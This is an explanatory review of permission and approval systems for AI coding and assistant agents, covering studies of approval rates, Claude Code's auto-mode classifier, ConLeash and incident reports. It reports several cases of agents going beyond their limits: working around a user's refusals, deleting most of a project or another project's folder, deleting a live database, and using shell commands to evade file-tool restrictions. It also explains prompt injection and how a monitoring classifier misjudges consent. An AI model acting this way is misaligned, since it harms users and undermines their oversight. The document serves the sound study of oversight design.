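The answers about the airport call suggest that people can welcome an action that goes beyond the task. But people also approved actions they had ruled out before the simulated day, when they were asked how the agent should handle certain actions. In the group with rules, participants saw 56 prompts for unrequested actions that they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

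Setting rules did not protect people better. The agent carried out 60% of the unrequested actions when people set rules, compared with 40% when they answered every request. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day.

It is unclear why they then approved so many. Fatigue is unlikely to be the reason, because they saw about 11 prompts each, fewer than the 18 seen by people who answered every request. They may have trusted requests more because they had set the rules themselves, but Yan did not collect their reasons. Participants who had chosen "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts for it, so the approval rates in the table cover the more willing participants. That selection can't explain the gap between 60% and 40%, because those figures include the actions that "never" rules blocked.

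Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules. This weakens the random comparison, but the result was similar without those recruits. The greater limitation is that the agent could not spend anyone's money or read anyone's messages.

### How often do people catch a dangerous command?

The best-known figures on real requests come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Both articles promote auto mode, in which a language-model classifier decides whether to allow risky actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps.

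A 97% approval rate is as poor a measure of attention as a high grant rate on phones, because most of the commands may be harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, and suggests that they examine plans more closely. But people can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different solution. The 97% also leaves out people who no longer see prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

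Anthropic's experiment is better evidence about attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded the answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

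The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

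The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this drop, but the later results could also include more people who were careless from the start, because people who click through prompts quickly may reach 50 sooner. Anthropic does not say how many testers reached 50 prompts, or whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

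The testers were also not protecting their own work. A programmer with years of files on her laptop would probably be more careful, but she would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

The classifier does less well when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the change's history on a shared server, or treat approval of one action as covering a similar one later. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

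Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than its experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures do not show how much harm auto mode prevented, because the company did not assign people to a mode at random, and people may use auto mode for different work. Flagged sessions may also tend to be more serious in one mode than in the other.

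### Does a repeated yes express a preference?

Programmers report more varied habits than a 97% approval rate might suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. They could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

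These volunteers were describing their own behavior and may have overstated how careful they are, so their answers are more informative about which requests they consider risky. When an agent wants to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, 76.6% said they check more carefully, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Almost everyone was more willing to let an agent read than to let it make changes, but 61.7% said they would never give it access to sensitive data.

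People can become less cautious when requests are repetitive or they are short of time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but then saw many similar requests and said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, and that a system should not treat it as a lasting preference.

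However, people often make their approvals permanent. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt, and 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Many of the rules are very broad, such as one that allows any command starting with "python". Someone might add this rule to stop prompts about a harmless test, but it would also let the agent run a Python program that deletes the project.

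As with phone permissions, a system that learns from past answers could repeat such mistakes. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted their participants' answers correctly 85.1% of the time. But they tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out every case in which the person wanted to be asked again next time. Of the 7,563 remaining decisions, 5,244 were grants, so granting every request would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without a person's past answers, the model was right only 66.9% of the time.

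The model was therefore useful mainly because it could learn from people's past answers, and the researchers had encouraged those people to think about privacy. Hurried approvals would probably be a poorer guide.

People can approve fewer individual actions and still supervise an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes Anthropic's study of millions of interactions. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during a task. Intervening this way can keep a long task on course, but it is less useful against a command that deletes a folder in under a second.

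The scope of a refusal can also be unclear. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while fixing a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals. An agent that looks for another method may be doing what the user wants if they objected only to one command, but it is ignoring their answer if they objected to the result.

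### When approvals end in damaged files

Reports of damage show how approvals go wrong, but not how often. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of these 290 reports, 158 were confirmed incidents, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses that had not led to any known harm. Agents overwrote files in 44% of the incidents and attacks and deleted them in 39%. The rest involved leaked secrets such as passwords.

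The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the agent was running with automatic approval, which programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, a prompt gave the user too little information. Some cases involved both problems.

This does not prove that automatic approval is more dangerous than answering prompts, because nobody knows how many sessions in either mode ended without trouble, and people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a bad command they refused. Faults in the program around the model (218) and the model's own mistakes (168) each contributed to more cases, and one case could have several causes.

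Users in the 31 cases with uninformative prompts could not have seen the danger however carefully they read, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed commands that were clearly dangerous. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. When the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it displayed a long chain of commands and offered not to ask again before running "sed -i". This command changes files directly, so a user who accepted the offer could also have approved edits to other files.

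Blocking an action did not always work either. In 77 of the reports, a restriction on the agent's own file tools did not apply to shell commands. For example, if a user stopped the agent from opening a file with its reading tool, the agent could still display the file with the command "cat", so the user could wrongly believe the file was protected.

Permissions could also outlast the task that prompted them. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its protection against deletion to let it delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

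## Which phone and browser lessons carry over to AI agents, and which do not?

Asking for permission in context, narrowing what a grant covers and letting grants expire all make sense for AI agents too. Standing permission for a named capability, such as "send email", carries over badly because an agent can use one capability in many more ways than a phone app can.

### What phone permissions take for granted

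A phone's permissions come from a list that the platform's designers wrote in advance, but agents have no fixed list. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent discover an outside service's tools while it is working. Yan collected 538 tools from only 36 MCP servers, the programs that provide them. Wu and colleagues think install-time lists suit agents badly because nobody knows at the start which data a task will need. They make an exception for connecting an account, which a user can still do once in advance.

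Phones also show few prompts. The 157 people in the American field study of runtime prompts each answered about 17 in six weeks. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 work sessions from six developers and counted 1,435 tool calls. Asking for approval of every call would have meant about 29 prompts per session.

Apps read data often, but a phone avoids most prompts by reusing the user's first answer. This works best when the program will do much the same thing next time. A map app's code doesn't change between updates, so the app will probably use the location tomorrow as it did today. Even on phones, the first answer was wrong more than a third of the time for people whose answers varied with the situation. An agent adds another source of variation, because it may take different steps when given the same task twice.

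An agent can also do more than its user wanted without exceeding its permissions. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that he had given an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited the project's introduction.

A phone's camera permission covers only the camera, but permission to use an agent's tool can cover very different actions, even when the tool has a clear name. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user approves a file-search tool while the agent is looking through a folder of sales documents, and the agent later uses it to search her entire home directory. Claude Code lets users limit an "always allow" rule to one project, but for an MCP tool this doesn't restrict which folders the tool can search.

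Yan tested whether a language model could sort tools by consequences that people understand, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation, "never" rules based on the model's labels failed to block 14% of the tools they should have. The error rate for ordinary tools may be lower, because Yan deliberately included ambiguous ones. But the model relied on developers' descriptions of their tools, and Yan did not test it on misleading descriptions.

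Most phone permissions protect data, and nobody can undo a leak. An agent can also delete files, spend money and send messages in the user's name. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they were less likely to allow a deletion than other requests. They also cared whether they could recover from a mistake, and one interviewee relied on backups for this. The researchers recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action, and how. Felt and colleagues' 2012 procedure for phones also began with whether an action can be undone, which matters even more for agents.

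Finally, a stranger can sometimes change what an agent does by sending its owner an email, which normally wouldn't work with a weather app. An agent reads emails, web pages and documents, and Michael and Roesner note that agents unavoidably mix up instructions and data. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by planting commands in text that an agent will read. Permission to read a mailbox and permission to send email may each seem reasonable, but together they could let a stranger's email make the agent forward private messages.

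### Which lessons survive

A prompt that appears just before an email goes out can show the recipient, text and attachment, which a list of permissions approved at the start could not. People also care whether a request fits the task, and 67.3% of Salerno's respondents said they were less likely to allow one that didn't. But context helps less with an agent than on a phone, because an agent chooses its own steps and may ask for approval of the twentieth while the user is doing something else.

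Limiting a grant to specific resources may work better for agents than for phones. A phone permission can limit which data an app receives, but not where the data go afterwards. An agent's tool call often includes a destination, so a grant can cover only one recipient or one folder. Of Salerno's respondents, 81.3% said that clear limits make people more willing to agree.

A grant can also cover part of a resource. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which a user can type that an agent may see her calendar for July. The system turns this into a formal permission, which she can check and edit. But grants can overlap, so if she removes one, another may still allow the same access, and she has to keep track of this herself.

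An agent's grant would most naturally lapse when the task ends, much as an extension's activeTab access ends when the user leaves the site. Android waits until an app has gone unused for months before revoking its permissions, which would be too slow for an agent that someone uses every day for different jobs.

Refusals need more care with agents than with phone apps, because an agent may look for another way to do what the user refused. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people refuse either a single action or a whole approach. An agent told "don't read my password file" could still try other ways to use the password, which "don't do anything that requires my password" would rule out.

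### An illustration: 41 messages to nine people

Suppose an agent sends 40 correct messages to eight people on a woman's behalf, then mistakenly tries to message a ninth person. The table compares three kinds of approval in this case.

| What each approval covers | Prompts | Does she get a prompt about the mistake? | What she has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 41 | Yes, the 41st | A wrong recipient, after 40 correct messages |
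| All messages to one recipient | 9 | Yes, the ninth | A name she has not approved before |
| All messages | 1 | No | The mistake itself, after the message has gone |

If she spends ten seconds on each prompt, approving every message takes almost seven minutes, and approving each recipient once takes a minute and a half. Approving by recipient also makes the mistake easier to spot, because she sees a prompt only when there is a new name to check. If she approves every message, she has to stay alert through 40 prompts that need no correction.

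With fewer prompts, she never sees 32 of the 41 messages before they go out. Only approval per message would prompt her before the agent sent one of the eight people the wrong file. She could limit each grant to one recipient and one file, but if every message had a different attachment, she would be back to 41 prompts. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent send each person files from one folder. Approval per recipient saves no prompts for a recruiter whose agent writes to 41 different candidates.

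Yan proposes that an agent could suggest such a rule after the user has approved the same recipient several times, and still ask about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, because repeated approvals may only show that she is tired of prompts.

### ConLeash: choosing the scope at the prompt

Li and colleagues built a system called ConLeash that offers several scopes in the prompt itself. It sits between the agent and its MCP tools and describes each call in four respects: where the data come from, where they go, whether they are sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. The call goes ahead without a prompt only if an earlier approval covers it in all four respects. In the paper's notation, a call φ lies within an approval φ′ under this condition:

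φ ⊑ φ′ ⇔ (lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′) ∧ (lₒ ⊑ lₒ′) ∧ (τ ⊑ τ′) ∧ (E ⊑ E′)

Here lᵢ is the source, lₒ the destination, τ the sensitivity and E the set of effects. If a user lets the agent read files in a sales folder, it can read another price list there without asking. It has to ask before searching the user's home directory, because that is a broader source, or before deleting the price list, because that is a different effect. For an email with an attachment, the options limit both the files and the recipients. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, and these override any approval.

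A language model assigns the four labels, and fixed rules then compare them. The comparison takes 8.2 milliseconds, which is the system overhead reported in the abstract, but the labelling takes another 4.69 seconds per call. Labelling the 41 messages in the illustration would add more than three minutes. Li and colleagues expect preparing and storing labels in advance to remove most of the delay.

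ConLeash made the right decision in 98.2% of 3,538 test steps. This score mostly shows that the software follows its own rules, because the researchers worked out the right decisions by simulating its approval procedure.

The researchers also replayed the 50 developer sessions, in which they had identified 291 calls that went beyond earlier approvals. ConLeash caught 278 of them. Choosing "always allow" for a whole tool caught none, because that permission stops all further prompts for the tool. Claude Code's auto mode, which looks for dangerous actions rather than departures from earlier approvals, caught six. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless or even welcome, but in one clearly worrying case, an agent that had been working on one project deleted a folder in another.

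To see how people use these options, the researchers recruited 16 participants through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Each participant answered prompts in six replayed tasks, three with ConLeash and three with the ordinary choices of "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" for a tool. In four of the tasks, the agent went beyond the request. In one, it emailed a project update to a client's engineers as requested, then tried to send confidential revenue figures to people at other companies.

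With ConLeash, 46.3% of decisions were lasting grants, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. ConLeash's lasting grants were limited to a particular scope, and they let 41.9% of tool calls proceed without another prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. Participants' median confidence about what they had permitted was 5 out of 5 with ConLeash and 3 with the ordinary prompts.

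The preference is weak evidence, because one of the system's authors ran each session over a video call. Participants may also have been more careful than usual, because 13 of the 16 said before the tasks that they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, yet they seldom chose it in the ordinary condition. A narrow grant also protects a user only if they refuse when the agent later asks to go beyond it.

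In three further tasks, participants wrote their own prohibitions and then worked with a live agent. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else. The other three failed because their wording was vague, as in "don't touch my photos".

### Rules written before the work begins

Rules written in advance did less well in Yan's study, where the agent carried out more unrequested actions when people had set rules than when they approved every action or a model screened requests first. After statistical adjustment, the rules group had a rate 20.1 percentage points higher than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points higher than the group with model screening, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

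The rules caused few of these actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the group with rules, people approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The rules about private data suggest why most people preferred "ask" to "never" or "allow". Every action that read private data that day went beyond the tasks, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything the tasks required. But only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". People could not have known that no legitimate task would need the data. "Never" rules for other kinds of action did block 11 actions that the tasks required.

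Setting rules didn't clearly save time either. Including setup, people with rules averaged 129 seconds on decisions, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved everything, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over weeks of use, the time saved might add up.

The study tested only four broad categories, so it doesn't show how well a rule for a single recipient would work. The three systems also differed in several ways at once. Still, the study and the ConLeash results together suggest that people find it easier to set a limit when they are considering a particular action or task. The person who protected a tax form knew which file mattered and didn't have to imagine every future case, as someone setting a rule for all private data did.

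### How many decisions can a model predict confidently?

An agent could also predict people's answers instead of asking for rules. Wu and colleagues' model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was confident, but it was confident in only 25.9% of the 7,563 test decisions, or about 1,960. If it had made only those decisions, it would have got about 110 wrong and left about 5,600 for the user.

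The model could replace fewer than 25.9% of prompts, because the "always" and "never" answers it was tested on made up about 44.5% of the answers in the user study. Its confident predictions therefore correspond to about 12% of all answers.

When the model had to predict every decision, it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where people had refused. It made the opposite mistake with payment details, refusing 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed. Wrongly refusing is safer than wrongly sharing, but it would stop an agent from making most purchases.

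Wu and colleagues emphasise that people's choices are often consistent within one area of life, which makes prediction possible. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests how well language models imitate people's privacy choices, describes the same data as highly varied between people and between situations. Both descriptions fit, because more than 84% of participants gave the same answer to every request about entertainment or about smart homes, but fewer than half did so for finance, travel or shopping. The model is therefore likely to be most useful in areas where mistakes do the least harm.

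### Does "always allow" cost more than constant prompts?

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that "always allow" reduces interruptions by silently widening what an agent can do. Each such click adds permissions, and only two of the 21 agent systems they examined offered any way to narrow them. All three also worked on ConLeash, which addresses this problem.

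Wang and colleagues' main example doesn't quite fit the argument that many small approvals can add up to a danger. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to settings that gave the agent access to the live system, so the example shows the danger of a broad grant.

Wang and colleagues also make the opposing case, that constant prompts protect people very little. They say a request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts and turn users into "OK-button machines". They support this by saying that people click through more than 90% of browser security warnings, but the study they cite is about security analysts' alarms. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence, since its testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. For someone who approves everything, 41 prompts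 stop no more mistakes than one, so "always allow" is worse only for people who would have caught a mistake.

Letting a model decide would avoid both problems, but Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved, because a model lacks information the user never gave it, and planted text that misleads the agent might also mislead the model that checks it. They answer the objection that models are improving quickly by arguing that a better model would still lack that information. Anthropic's results support this, since most of the misses it examined in its classifier were misjudgements about whether the user had consented.

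Their argument from industry practice is weaker. As of April 2026, they found no product that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. But that doesn't show human approval works better, and Anthropic has since made model review the default for many Claude Code users.

Wang and colleagues suggest that agents ask for approval only before risky actions and clear up ambiguities while the user is still describing the task. They also want agents to tell users when their "always allow" choices have added up to much broader access, and to let them reduce it. These notices would resemble the reminders phones show about background location. They have not yet tested any of these ideas with users.
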